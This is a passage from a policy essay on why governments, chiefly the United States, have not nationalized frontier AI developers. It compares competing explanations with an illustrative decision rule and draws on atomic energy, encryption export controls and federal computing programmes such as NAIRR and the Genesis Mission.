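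This explanation, at least in its simple form, doesn't fit the events of late November 2026 well, as Ya Libnan reports them. Amodei's proposals included a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, said there was "no path forward without regulation". If these companies controlled policy, they would presumably have got some of what they asked for.

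If David Sacks is right about regulatory capture, the companies could be seeking influence through regulation and failing to get it. They also asked for oversight rather than public ownership, and their influence may explain why nationalization isn't being considered without explaining why there is so little regulation. But Anthropic lost its federal customers after its quarrel with the Pentagon, which suggests that a company's influence depends heavily on whether it is in favour with the government. Influence of this kind is a better explanation of which companies prosper than of why all of them are private.

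### Late recognition

Officials may have been slow to understand the technology. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, the US government may seek more control as it becomes more aware of AI's implications for national security. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, who set out the idea of soft nationalization in 2024, see a wide gap between policymakers, who focus on current security problems, and researchers who worry about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They think officials might need three to five years to catch up.

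One early reader of their work went further, arguing that if the government became really alarmed, it would solve the legal and economic problems of a takeover. In the reader's view, those problems look decisive only while officials treat AI as a normal technology. If the reader is right, the legal explanation is secondary, because courts and compensation matter mostly when nobody has cared enough to get past them.

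By 2026 the US government knew, at least in general terms, that AI mattered, so ignorance was no longer a good explanation for leaving it in private hands. The White House was calling AI decisive, and the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. But an intelligence agency can understand a model long before a congressional committee does, and a politician can call AI strategic while thinking of it as an industry like any other.

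Late recognition may also have caused some of the dependence that now holds governments back. If officials were only slow to notice, government control should grow quickly once they do, but noticing will not be enough if they lack the people to run a laboratory.

### Control that passes by steps

Cheng and Katzke expect the US government to tighten its control over AI step by step as security concerns grow, rather than start an AI version of the Manhattan Project. They think it would take ownership only as a last resort. They describe thirteen sets of measures it could choose from, many with precedents in other industries. Officials could work permanently inside a laboratory, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. The government could approve large training runs in advance, require security clearances for researchers, or appoint directors, as it did at the mortgage companies Fannie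 Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008.

They give three reasons for this view. A takeover would remove competition and incentives that they think help keep the United States ahead. It would be legally and politically very difficult, especially where a laboratory belongs to a company as large as Google. And the government can meet its security needs with a combination of lesser measures. Only one of their three scenarios includes a full takeover, of a fictional biotech start-up in 2035 whose AI makes it easy to design lethal viruses. Ownership makes sense there because the government wants to stop a technology from spreading and doesn't much need the company to keep innovating.

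The Cairo Review arranges similar measures in three stages. The government first learns what the laboratories are doing through reports and testing. It then requires permission for some training runs and releases. Finally, it brings the laboratories into classified work, with secure facilities and government priority in a crisis. The laboratories end up resembling defence contractors, privately owned but bound to the state.

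*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes the boldest version of the claim. It argues that strategic technologies pass from private innovation to government gatekeeping, that this outcome was "structurally determined", and that security incidents, new capabilities and foreign competitors affect only the timing. It treats the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an instance of this pattern but says the pattern does not depend on how the courts rule, so it is hard to see what evidence could count against the claim.

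Cheng and Katzke's version has a milder form of the same problem. A reader objected that a government contract or a reporting rule is ordinary policy and hardly nationalization of any kind. Cheng and Katzke agreed that the term fits such light interventions poorly. If every intervention counts as a step toward nationalization, the claim is true of any government that intervenes at all.

If this explanation is right, government control should accumulate over time. The record is mixed. Biden's reporting requirement lasted just over a year before Trump rescinded it, and the rule on exporting model weights never took full effect. But the following year brought early access to models, the June shutdown and, by some accounts, informal approval of releases. A measure that the next president can quickly cancel gives the state less lasting control than a statute or a board seat would.

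### A rule for comparing them

A simple rule makes it easier to compare these explanations. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that a state takes over a developer only if

(1 − *d*)*V* − *c* > *sV*

Here *V* is the value of the AI capability to the state, and *s* is the share of that value the state can already use while the company stays private. A takeover would destroy a share *d*, for example because researchers resign or investors withdraw, and would have a political, legal and financial cost *c*. The left side is what the state would have after a takeover, and the right side is what it has without one.

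| Main explanation | *V* | *s* | *d* | *c* | Value if it takes over | Value if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Market or dependence | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Legal obstacles | 100 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Late recognition (*V* as officials see it) | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The company stays private in every row. In the first row, the state already has nearly everything it wants. In the second, it has only half, but a takeover would wreck the rest. We therefore can't tell which explanation is right from the fact that AI is still in private hands.

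The rule can also be written as *s* + *d* < 1 − *c*/*V*. With a value of 100 and a cost of 5, a takeover is worthwhile only if *s* and *d* sum to less than 0.95. An outside observer who sees no takeovers can infer at most that the sum is high, which is why cooperation and dependence are so hard to tell apart.

Industry influence could enter through *c*, if companies can make a takeover politically difficult, or through what officials believe about *d*. Companies have an incentive to tell the government that a takeover would ruin them, and the government has few independent ways to check. jhallard notes that officials can see benchmark scores, audit trails and willingness to agree to terms, but will struggle to see how fast a laboratory is improving or which staff matter. Some of the warnings come from outside the companies. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whose remarks the Foundation for American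 Innovation has collected, called compulsion under the Defense Production Act "quasi-nationalization". He also warned that merely designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk would make investors doubt whether its next round was worth funding. If he is right, *d* starts to rise before any takeover.

Gradual control adds an option the rule leaves out. Suppose a testing agreement raised *s* from 0.5 to 0.7 at a cost of 2. The state would then have 68, more than the 45 it would get from a takeover or the 50 it has now. This is roughly Cheng and Katzke's argument in numbers. Threats can also raise *s*. Rozenshtein observes that the Pentagon did not need to win in court if its threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. Some apparent cooperation may result from threats to use powers the government might not have.

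The rule also treats the state as one careful decision-maker, but much of the American record looks like drift. The rule still helps identify which events would be informative.

### What would tell them apart

The best test is how a government responds when a company refuses. If a comparable rival is available, the state can switch suppliers. Suppose switching lowers *s* only from 0.9 to 0.87 in the cooperation case. A takeover would still be worth 85, slightly less than what the state keeps. Almost every explanation predicts that a government will switch when it loses so little by doing so, so a refusal of this kind is evidence of little except that competition keeps *s* high.

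A refusal is much stronger evidence when it leaves the state with no good substitute. If *s* falls to 0.2, taking over is worth 85 against 20 in the cooperation case, and the state should seize the company or force new terms on it. In the dependence case the takeover is worth 45, still more than 20, and the state would back down only if *d* were above 0.75. Dependence would therefore have to be very strong to protect a defiant company, close to jhallard's scenario in which the government ends up owning a laboratory that is no longer at the frontier. A refusal probably raises *d* as well, since the staff who agree with it are the most likely to leave.

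Hiring skilled staff should separate the dependence explanation from the market explanation. It lowers *d* if a government cannot take over because it lacks competent people, but changes nothing if the obstacle is the loss of private capital and competition. Competent officials also get more out of a contract, however, which could raise *s*. If *d* fell from 0.5 to 0.3 and *s* stayed the same, a takeover would be worth 65 and private ownership 50. If *s* also rose to 0.7, private ownership would be worth 70, more than the takeover's 65, and the company would stay private. So it matters whether the government uses its new staff to build models or to become a better customer.

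Comparing countries tests the legal explanation. If constitutional law is the reason Washington has not taken over its AI developers, countries with weaker protections for property, most obviously China, should have taken over theirs. Private ownership in China would count against the legal explanation, but it would not establish any particular alternative, because a government that can steer companies without owning them may have a high *s* as well as a low *c*.

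The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington towards deeper control: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. In the rule, a dangerous model or a geopolitical shock mainly raises *V*, while late discovery lowers the state's estimate of *s*. Military dependence does some of both, because it makes the models more valuable and an interruption more dangerous.

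A higher *V* alone may not lead to a takeover. If *V* doubles to 200, a takeover is worth 175 against 180 without one in the cooperation case, and 95 against 100 in the dependence case, so neither state takes over. When *s* and *d* add up to 1, no increase in *V* is enough. In the legal case, a takeover becomes the better choice, at 120 against 100, because the legal cost stays the same while *V* rises. The late-recognition case changes most. Once officials see that *V* is 100 and not 10, a takeover is worth 75 against 50. If a shock leads to a rapid takeover, then law or ignorance of *V* was probably the main obstacle.

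The table gives the behaviour to expect if each explanation were the main one. Several could be true at once.

| Main explanation | A company refuses and no rival can replace it | The state builds in-house skill | States with fewer legal limits | After a shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Seizes the company or forces new terms | Little change | Leave willing companies private | No takeover while companies deliver |
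| Market | Offers money or backs down | Ownership still looks too costly | Also rely on private capital if they want to lead | Subsidies and large orders |
| Dependence | Backs down or bargains | State attempts more itself | Stay out if they also lack staff | Spending on staff and computing first |
| Legal obstacles | Goes to the limit of the law, then asks for more power | No change | Take over | Takeover once emergency law permits it |
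| Industry influence | Yields to favoured companies and punishes others | Little change unless officials stop relying on companies' advice | Depends on companies' access to officials | Mild rules that suit the largest companies |
| Late recognition | Reacts strongly only once it sees the value | Understands sooner and intervenes sooner | Timing follows understanding, not law | Sudden expansion of control |
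| Control by steps | Adds conditions and vetoes | More testing and supervision | Different methods, similar control | The next step, with ownership last |

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tests the first column only if no other supplier could do the same work. Public computing programmes are relevant to the second column, China to the third, and the Mythos and Fable 5 episodes to the last.

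### How much each kind of evidence is worth

Public statements are the weakest evidence, because they commit the speaker to little and the speaker usually has an audience in mind. A president who praises free enterprise may believe in it or may be reassuring investors, and a company that asks for regulation may be frightened or may want to burden its competitors. Formal texts are somewhat better evidence, because agencies have to act on them, but an order can call an arrangement voluntary while officials make it clear that refusal would be unwise.

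Budgets are much better evidence, because money spent on one thing is not available for another. A government that regretted its dependence would fund researchers, chips and public laboratories, while one content with private supply would spend on contracts. Some of this spending is classified, however.

A government's behaviour in a conflict with a company is at least as good as evidence. When a company says no, the government has to show what it thinks it can do without and how much damage it will risk. An open conflict also produces court filings, in which both sides have to justify themselves in detail. But conflicts are rare, and the public ones are atypical, since most disagreements are probably settled privately.

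Records of internal deliberations could do more than any other source to separate these explanations. A memo that rejected a takeover because the researchers would resign would support the dependence explanation, and one that rejected it because the agencies already had full access would support the cooperation explanation. If no memo ever discussed a takeover, that would suggest officials never considered one. Even these records can mislead, because officials sometimes write them to justify a decision they have already made.

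Very little of this evidence is available for frontier AI. Marsha Blackburn's Senate draft mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures," so somebody in Congress has considered nationalization, and The Cairo Review takes the draft as a sign of contingency planning. It is not publicly known whether the executive branch has its own plan or any estimate of what a takeover would destroy. The government had not published its August testing framework, and it gave no specific evidence for the security flaw behind the June shutdown. It also has not clearly explained its share purchases to the public. According to Lawfare, when senators asked for the legal basis of the Defense Department's stakes in companies, a senior official said that department lawyers had worked on it and declined to say when Congress would receive it.

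## Atomic energy and the record of earlier strategic technologies

Older technologies have left a much fuller record than frontier AI, and people mention the atomic bomb most often. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the lack of state involvement in AI as a departure from nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. In 2024, a congressional commission asked for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AI. Whether private AI is a departure depends on what the state controlled in the earlier cases, and on whether atomic energy was typical of them.

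### How the state came to own atomic energy

The Manhattan Project was the US Army's wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. It had cost nearly $2 billion by the time it ended in 1946, about $33 billion in today's money, or 0.3 percent of American output in 1943–45. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission only in late 1938, so no company had a product to sell or a factory to convert. Nobody knew the best way to make fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction), so the Army paid for several methods at once.

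Private firms and universities did much of the work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide ran a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory.

After the war, Congress had to decide who would own the plants, the stockpile and the knowledge. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave nearly everything to a new five-member Atomic Energy Commission.

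- *Plants.* The Commission became the exclusive owner of all facilities that produced fissile material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.
- *Material.* It also owned all fissile material in the country, including any that someone might produce later. A laboratory could hold some with permission but could never own it, and no applicant could receive enough for a weapon.
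- *Inventions.* Nobody could patent an invention useful solely for making fissile material or atomic weapons. Congress cancelled existing patents of this kind and promised their holders compensation.
- *Information.* "Restricted data" meant all data on atomic weapons, on the production of fissile material and on its use for power, unless the Commission decided that publication was safe. Secrecy was therefore the default, even for a discovery made outside the government. Passing on such data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

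A history of classification that the Federation of American Scientists hosts describes the secrecy rules as a continuation of the Manhattan Project's own controls.

The Act let companies run plants that the government owned. The Commission could continue existing contracts or sign new ones for companies to produce fissile material in its facilities. Contractors had to report on their work, accept frequent inspections, follow the Commission's security rules and get permission to subcontract. The FBI investigated anyone who was to see restricted data. General Electric took over Hanford from DuPont on these terms in 1946, and contractors still run the American nuclear weapons laboratories today.

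The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took little from private owners. Most of the property the Atomic Energy Commission received came from the Army and other federal agencies, and Congress mainly prevented a private nuclear industry from starting. Nationalizing a frontier AI developer, by contrast, would mean taking a working business from its shareholders.

In the Act's opening section, Congress also stated that any law on the subject would need revision from time to time, and it listed "strengthening free competition in private enterprise" among the Act's aims. But the Act barred licences for almost any use of atomic energy that also produced fissile material. Uranium reactors make plutonium as they run, so this effectively ruled out privately owned power stations.

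The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies build and own reactors under licence, but it kept all "special nuclear material", its new name for fissile material, under government ownership. A power company could therefore own a reactor but not the uranium inside it. A law of August 1964 allowed private ownership of the fuel too, while the government kept the weapons. According to a statutory note reproduced by the legal reference site CustomsMobile, the 1964 law left intact the Atomic Energy Commission's power to regulate the material and control its export.

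In *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, a 2023 opinion article in The Hill, James Erwin of the lobby group Americans for Tax Reform cites the Atomic Energy Commission as a warning. He was responding to a proposal that the government own AI infrastructure and let companies operate it, as the Commission did with nuclear facilities. He argues that the Commission put weapons before cheap electricity, lied about its bomb tests, and discredited nuclear energy so badly that Washington abolished the agency in the 1970s. Since 1990, the United States has closed more nuclear plants than it has opened.

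The weapons tests and the dishonesty are fair criticisms of an agency that outsiders could not easily check. The decline of nuclear power is weaker evidence against state ownership, because companies could own reactors from 1954 and Erwin himself partly blames overregulation. The Commission also built bombs, which was what the government most wanted from it.

### What atomic energy had that AI lacks

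The federal government was the only possible customer for the atomic bomb in the United States. It paid for the research, specified the product and bought all of it. Frontier AI developers found paying businesses and consumers while the armed forces were still minor customers, and those buyers would remain if the government cancelled its contracts.

Atomic energy also depended on fissile material, which is scarce and hard to make, and Congress could assign an owner to every gram of it. Compute is the closest equivalent in AI, since few firms can make the most advanced chips and the US government already controls their export. But chips have many other uses, and a finished model is a file. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* points out that anyone with a model's weights can copy them in minutes.

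Atomic energy had no commercial market in 1946. The government had few private owners to compensate and no investors who might panic, and its monopoly took no customers from existing businesses. A takeover of frontier AI would face all three problems. AI researchers have also published their work for decades, so a law making it secret by default would come too late for most of the basic methods.

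These differences make atomic energy a poor guide to what Washington will do with AI, but they don't rule out state ownership. The government could own data centres, or even a model, and hire a company to run them, as it did with the plutonium plant at Hanford.

### How often the US government has controlled important innovations

Atomic energy may also be an unusual case. Bill Anderson-Samways, an AI governance researcher, compiled 27.5 important innovations from 1880 to 2023, including the aeroplane, the computer and the first synthetic virus. He looked for three kinds of technology that might resemble artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks: general-purpose technologies, ambitious goals that a scientific field had deliberately pursued and reached, and technologies with both civilian and military uses.

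A research fellow later used these cases to estimate how often the US government had been in control, meaning that it could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. A joint project with a company could count as control, but ordinary regulation could not. Where several parties shared an innovation, the fellow counted a fraction of it for the government. The government's total was 7.7 of 27.5 innovations, or 28 percent.

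The other 72 percent includes universities and foreign governments, so it does not measure private control. Even so, the figure suggests that strategic technologies are usually outside Washington's control.

Two adjustments make the comparison with AI closer. The fellow separated projects during the world wars and the Cold War from those in peacetime, and expensive projects from cheap ones. A project counted as expensive if its cost, as a share of the economy at the time, would equal more than a billion dollars today.

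| Group of innovations | Under US government control | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.7 | 27.5 | 28% |
| World wars and Cold War | 5.4 | 15.5 | 35% |
| Peacetime | 2.3 | 12 | 19% |
| Billion-dollar projects | 3 | 8 | 38% |
| Cheaper projects | 4.7 | 19.5 | 24% |

Because frontier AI is expensive, the fellow counted each expensive case three times, which gave (3 × 3 + 4.7) / (3 × 8 + 19.5), or about 31 percent. A scenario with a cold war between the United States and China over the next ten years gave 30 percent, compared with 20 percent for a peaceful scenario.

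The differences are suggestive at best, as the fellow accepts. There are only eight expensive projects, so recoding one would change their figure from 38 percent to 25 or 50 percent. The wartime comparison is largely between the years from 1914 to 1991 and all others, and much else changed between those periods. The data showed no clear decline in government control over time, although people often assume that the state once directed innovation and has since lost the ability.

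A reader objected to how "control" was coded. The aeroplane scored zero, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all built aircraft for the government during the Second World War. The human genome also scored zero, although the government initiated, directed and largely funded the Human Genome Project. The reader also found the list arbitrary, since it mixed broad fields such as nanotechnology with single experiments and left out neural networks, the technique behind modern AI.

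The fellow replied that most of the labels came from Anderson-Samways and were reasonable on average. The Wright brothers, who invented the aeroplane, had no government affiliation at the time. The reader answered that by this standard AI could never come under government control either, because the inventors of neural networks in the 1940s and 1950s had little government involvement. The fellow conceded that the cases mixed early breakthroughs with later large-scale use, but said nobody knew which stage would matter most for AGI.

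The reader has the better argument if the question is who controls a technology once it is strategically important. The Wrights' independence in 1903 is little evidence of who decided what Boeing built in 1943. Counting both the aeroplane and the genome as fully government-controlled would raise the 28 percent figure to about 35 percent, which still leaves most innovations outside government control. A larger problem is that one number cannot separate ownership from influence. Boeing was a private company with an overwhelmingly powerful customer, and soft nationalization would put an AI developer in a position closer to Boeing's than to anything in the Manhattan Project.

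The study also estimated that contractors completed only 22 percent of the government-controlled innovations. But it counted everyone on the Manhattan Project as working primarily for the government, so the figure leaves out DuPont's part. It counted the engineers who built ENIAC, an early computer, as academics because they worked at the University of Pennsylvania under a military contract. Classifying just these two projects differently could change the figure a lot.

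### Leung's model of a strategic technology's life

Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, models how control shifts as a technology matures, which a base rate cannot show. She studies "strategic general purpose technologies", which have many uses, great economic value and serious consequences for national security. In her model, the state wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from risks, firms want profit, and researchers want to pursue their work. Relations among these three actors change over three phases.

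1. *Emergence and promise.* Scientific breakthroughs open a new field. Commercial returns are too uncertain for private investors, so the state pays and universities or government laboratories do the research.
2. *Commercialisation and proliferation.* Firms see a market, private money replaces public money, and products spread abroad. The armed forces try to adopt the technology, and officials begin to worry about hostile uses.
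3. *Consolidation and contestation.* A few firms come to dominate. Often after an accident or a case of misuse, the public becomes afraid and the state regulates more.

In Leung's model, money and the ability to innovate pass from the state to firms as a technology matures. The state's power to make law also becomes more useful, because there are now particular products and companies to regulate. The state therefore relies more on firms but has more reason to restrain them, above all from selling abroad. Its dependence on firms and its control over them grow together, although people often treat the two as opposites.

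Leung considered seven technologies for comparison with AI and chose aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, all in the United States. She left out nuclear technology, the most famous example of state ownership, because she rated it low as a general-purpose technology, despite its high economic value and security relevance. Her criteria also favour technologies that firms can profit from, so it is not surprising that firms matter in all her cases.

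She found that the model fit much of the history. As each technology matured, the state tried to stop firms and researchers from passing knowledge, skilled people or products to foreign adversaries. The state and firms also cooperated more. In the early 1980s the National Security Agency (NSA) realized that companies could provide the secure communications it needed much more cheaply than it could itself. Under a new programme, the NSA vetted products that companies proposed and worked with them to bring the approved ones to market. The firms gained government customers, and the NSA saw new products early. Frontier developers now make a similar exchange when they give agencies early access to their AI models.

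The three histories don't independently test Leung's model, though, because she used them to refine it after developing it from existing research and intuition. Her predictions about AI are a better test, because she made them in 2019. She expected AI firms to face more pressure to serve national defence and the state to tighten its grip through tools such as export controls. The export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 fits this very well. She also expected tighter legislation, but Washington has relied much more on orders and procurement than on new federal statutes. Her prediction that researchers would lose political influence is hard to judge, because they may have little say over policy and still be able to ruin a takeover by resigning, as jhallard argues.

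### Encryption: a strategic technology the state failed to hold

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* claims that government has taken authority over the national security applications of every dual-use technology that changes the balance of state power. It cites nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography. Cryptography is the most useful test of the claim, because the government openly tried to control it and the outcome is known.

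Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank transfers and private messages, but it can also hide the messages of criminals and foreign spies from the police and the NSA. By the early 1990s strong encryption was available from many companies. American firms had about half the world market, but one industry count found 210 foreign products alongside 288 American ones. Pretty Good Privacy, a free encryption program, was easy to download from the internet.

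The government's main tool was export control. Companies could sell strong encryption at home but needed permission to sell it abroad, and they rarely got it. Freethink's *Governing AGI* gives the limit for exported software as a 40-bit key, short enough for a well-equipped attacker to try every possible key. Firms disliked maintaining two versions of a product, so the weaker one often became the standard in the United States too, which reduced Americans' security as well as foreigners'.

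In April 1993 President Clinton backed a different approach, the Clipper chip, which manufacturers would build into telephones and similar devices. The chip offered stronger encryption than companies could then export, but the government would hold a copy of the keys in escrow and could decrypt a call with legal authorization. Leung describes several incentives for companies to adopt the chip, including easier export rules. Adoption was formally voluntary, though FBI files released in 1995 confirmed that the agency hoped to go beyond a voluntary scheme.

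The Clipper chip failed almost completely. Of 320 public comments, all but two were negative, and the Department of Energy was among the federal agencies that objected. Companies doubted that any foreign customer would buy a device if Washington held the keys. AT&T researchers found that users could bypass the escrow mechanism. The Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 devices to start the market, and fewer than 8,000 others were sold.

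A second version, announced in July 1996, gave the keys to private third parties instead of the government. Hardly anyone adopted it either. Companies complained of lost sales, and some supplied strong encryption through foreign subsidiaries. The administration loosened the export rules in September 1998 and went much further in January 2000.

The government thus lost control over the release of a technology it considered vital to national security. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* can defend its claim by stressing the words "in national security applications", because the government still decides which encryption its classified systems use. But that reading is nearly trivial, since any government can set rules for its own secrets. The claim matters for frontier AI only if it extends to models that everyone else uses, and the encryption dispute is a clear counterexample to the broader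 claim. The paper's summary mentions that cryptography spread "beyond regulatory reach".

The US government kept seeking access to encrypted data after it lost control over the release of encryption technology. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA had continued trying to weaken or bypass commercial encryption, and in 2015 and 2016 the FBI and Apple fought over access to locked iPhones. A government may give up a public power and pursue part of the same goal in secret, which makes its efforts hard for outsiders to measure.

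Frontier AI resembles encryption in some ways and fissile material in others. Open-weight models are like the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy, because anyone can download them and no export order can recall the copies. Customers can also turn to foreign developers. But the most capable American models mostly run on computers that their developers control, so a company can withdraw one everywhere at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The encryption disputes of the 1990s are therefore a better guide to open-weight models than to closed ones. They also suggest what may happen if open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones.

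### What the record supports

Dependence on private know-how does not by itself stop a state from owning a technology. The Army needed DuPont's engineers at Hanford, but it owned the plant and paid for their services. Defenders of the dependence explanation can reasonably reply that DuPont was a willing contractor with a large chemical business elsewhere, while an AI company would be giving up its main product. But that reply implies that dependence protects private ownership only when the company or its staff object to the new arrangement.

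The cooperation explanation does not fit atomic energy well either, because the government owned the plants even though its contractors gave it what it wanted. The NSA's arrangement with encryption firms is a much better example of cooperation making ownership unnecessary. Those firms had other customers who shared the cost of development, while the government was the only buyer of plutonium.

The record of earlier strategic technologies is good evidence for the market explanation. The government allowed private ownership of nuclear power when it wanted a civilian industry, and private demand defeated the Clipper chip. The record doesn't support the stronger claim that states cannot lead at the frontier. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bomb by trying several methods in parallel, the kind of exploration that Frey associates with decentralized systems. However, the project had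 wartime urgency and a single well-defined goal, and AI developers have no equally clear goal.

Law was a small obstacle to government control of atomic energy in 1946. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act within a year of Hiroshima and included compensation for private owners, but there was little private property to pay for. The episode therefore doesn't show how Congress would react to paying hundreds of billions of dollars to take over frontier AI. It does fit the explanation that governments were late to recognize AI's importance, because the bomb had already shown everyone that atomic energy mattered. AI has produced no comparable event, and officials can still reasonably disagree about how dangerous or valuable it is.

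The encryption dispute is close to good evidence of industry influence, since officials supported a proposed encryption product and abandoned it after companies objected. But customers also refused to buy the product and researchers found flaws in it, so lobbying was only part of the cause. The companies needed most of a decade to win on export controls, which suggests that their influence was limited while the security agencies were united against them.

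The idea that government control accumulates step by step gets the least support from this record. The government first owned atomic energy and later moved towards licensing, and it relaxed its initially strict export rules on encryption. Both changes came when officials wanted American firms to build or keep a commercial market, a motive that is already strong in AI.

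## Public computing against private spending

The US government paid for nearly all the early work on atomic energy but for almost none of today's frontier AI models. It chose instead to fund shared computing for university researchers and the use of AI in government science. Several writers and one congressional commission have proposed that it build frontier models too.

### Why the state moved first on the internet

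In 1969 four university computers exchanged the first message over ARPANET, a Defense Department network. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, describes the next two decades as a public project. The department's research agency set the agenda, federal agencies defined the protocols (the rules by which computers pass data to each other), and universities built the network. Private investors waited until they could see a market. Companies that arrived in the early 1990s built on a network the state had helped design, so officials could still influence it through standards and procurement.

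Investors in AI had no such reason to wait. Kim points out that the commercial potential of machine learning was visible early, and that a few technology firms already had the data and software engineers to pursue it, and later had the compute. The companies had built the technology by the time officials asked who should govern it.

The state did move first on the science, though. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, credits federal agencies with funding the first AI program in the 1950s and the first chatbot in the 1960s, and with advancing research on neural networks. AI may differ from the internet because public work on AI produced published methods that any company could use without dealing with the government again, whereas public work on the internet produced protocols that every later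 network had to share.

### A public machine of about the right size

When OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, the Energy Department owned a supercomputer that might have been able to do the same job. *The NAIRR Pilot*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimates that Summit, the department's machine at Oak Ridge with more than 27,500 graphics chips, would have needed about 73 days to train GPT-4, compared with the roughly 95 days OpenAI took.

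The estimate assumes that Summit did nothing else, ran at full speed and had enough memory. CSET also warns that machines designed for scientific simulation are harder to use for training. Even at half speed, the run would have taken about five months, so hardware alone didn't rule out a public GPT-4. But the government lacked most of the data and a team that knew how to train such a model, and it had no known plan to try.

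The hardware gap then widened quickly. Meta planned to buy more than 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024. CSET estimated that all the computers in the government's new research programme were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. That total included Summit, which was due to close in October 2024.

### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers free computing time, data and training. Congress ordered a task force to plan it. In 2023 the task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023).

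The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, started a two-year pilot in January 2024 that gave research projects computing time. Center for AI Policy's *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments* puts the federal contribution at $30 million. Microsoft added $20 million in cloud credits and Nvidia added $30 million in support, mostly computing time, so the two companies together contributed more than the government. CSET estimates that all the pilot's computing time combined could have trained GPT-3.5 once but not GPT-4.

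The pilot has lasted longer than planned. It had supported more than 800 projects by September 2026, when NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would lead a new operations centre for it. Government Executive (2026) describes NAIRR as becoming a permanent part of NSF's infrastructure, but it has no permanent status in law. According to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*, a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 that would give it that status. In August NSF announced $100 million for up to ten regional computing hubs, and it expects states, universities and companies to contribute.

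### The private side of the ledger

*Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, May 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that the private sector invests roughly $23,000 in AI for every dollar allotted to NAIRR. The paper doesn't give the totals behind the ratio. If CNAS used the pilot's $30 million, the private total would be about $690 billion, which looks more like the yearly capital spending of the largest technology firms than investment in AI companies.

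A ratio based on one small programme also exaggerates the imbalance. CSIS puts all federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025 and American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. That is a ratio of about 33 to 1. A podcast site's summary of Stanford's annual AI statistics, Product Impact Pod's *Stanford's AI Index Proves the US Can't Buy Its Way*, gives private investment of $285.9 billion for 2025, widening the ratio to nearly 90 to 1.

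Capital spending is larger still. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after their first-quarter results. In July Fortune reported that Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its own to between $195 billion and $205 billion, so the total is probably higher now. Not all of this is for AI, and much of the computing serves paying customers.

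### The Genesis Mission

The largest federal programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The Energy Department leads it through its 17 national laboratories. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) lists Anthropic, Oracle and Nvidia among the programme's partners.

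In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose its first 278 Genesis Mission projects, with $293 million available. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* reports that universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), released the same day, describes a programme spread across more than 15 agencies. The $5 billion includes research awards, and the agencies will also contribute datasets and facilities, so it is not a computing budget.

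The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counted 297 projects by October. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes the newest large awards, for work on fusion, rare-earth extraction, RNA structures and particle accelerators. These projects apply AI to science, and none is an attempt to build a general-purpose model that could compete with OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

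Congress came a little closer in 2025, when the One Big Beautiful Bill Act gave the department $150 million through 2026 for the national laboratories to create "transformational artificial intelligence models" with industry. According to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, the companies would gain access to decades of archived scientific data and to new data from supercomputer simulations of nuclear reactions or ageing materials. Developers want it because they are running short of good training material.

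Some state-owned supercomputers run models owned by companies. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. The laboratory gets secure access to a frontier model, but its staff don't learn how to train one.

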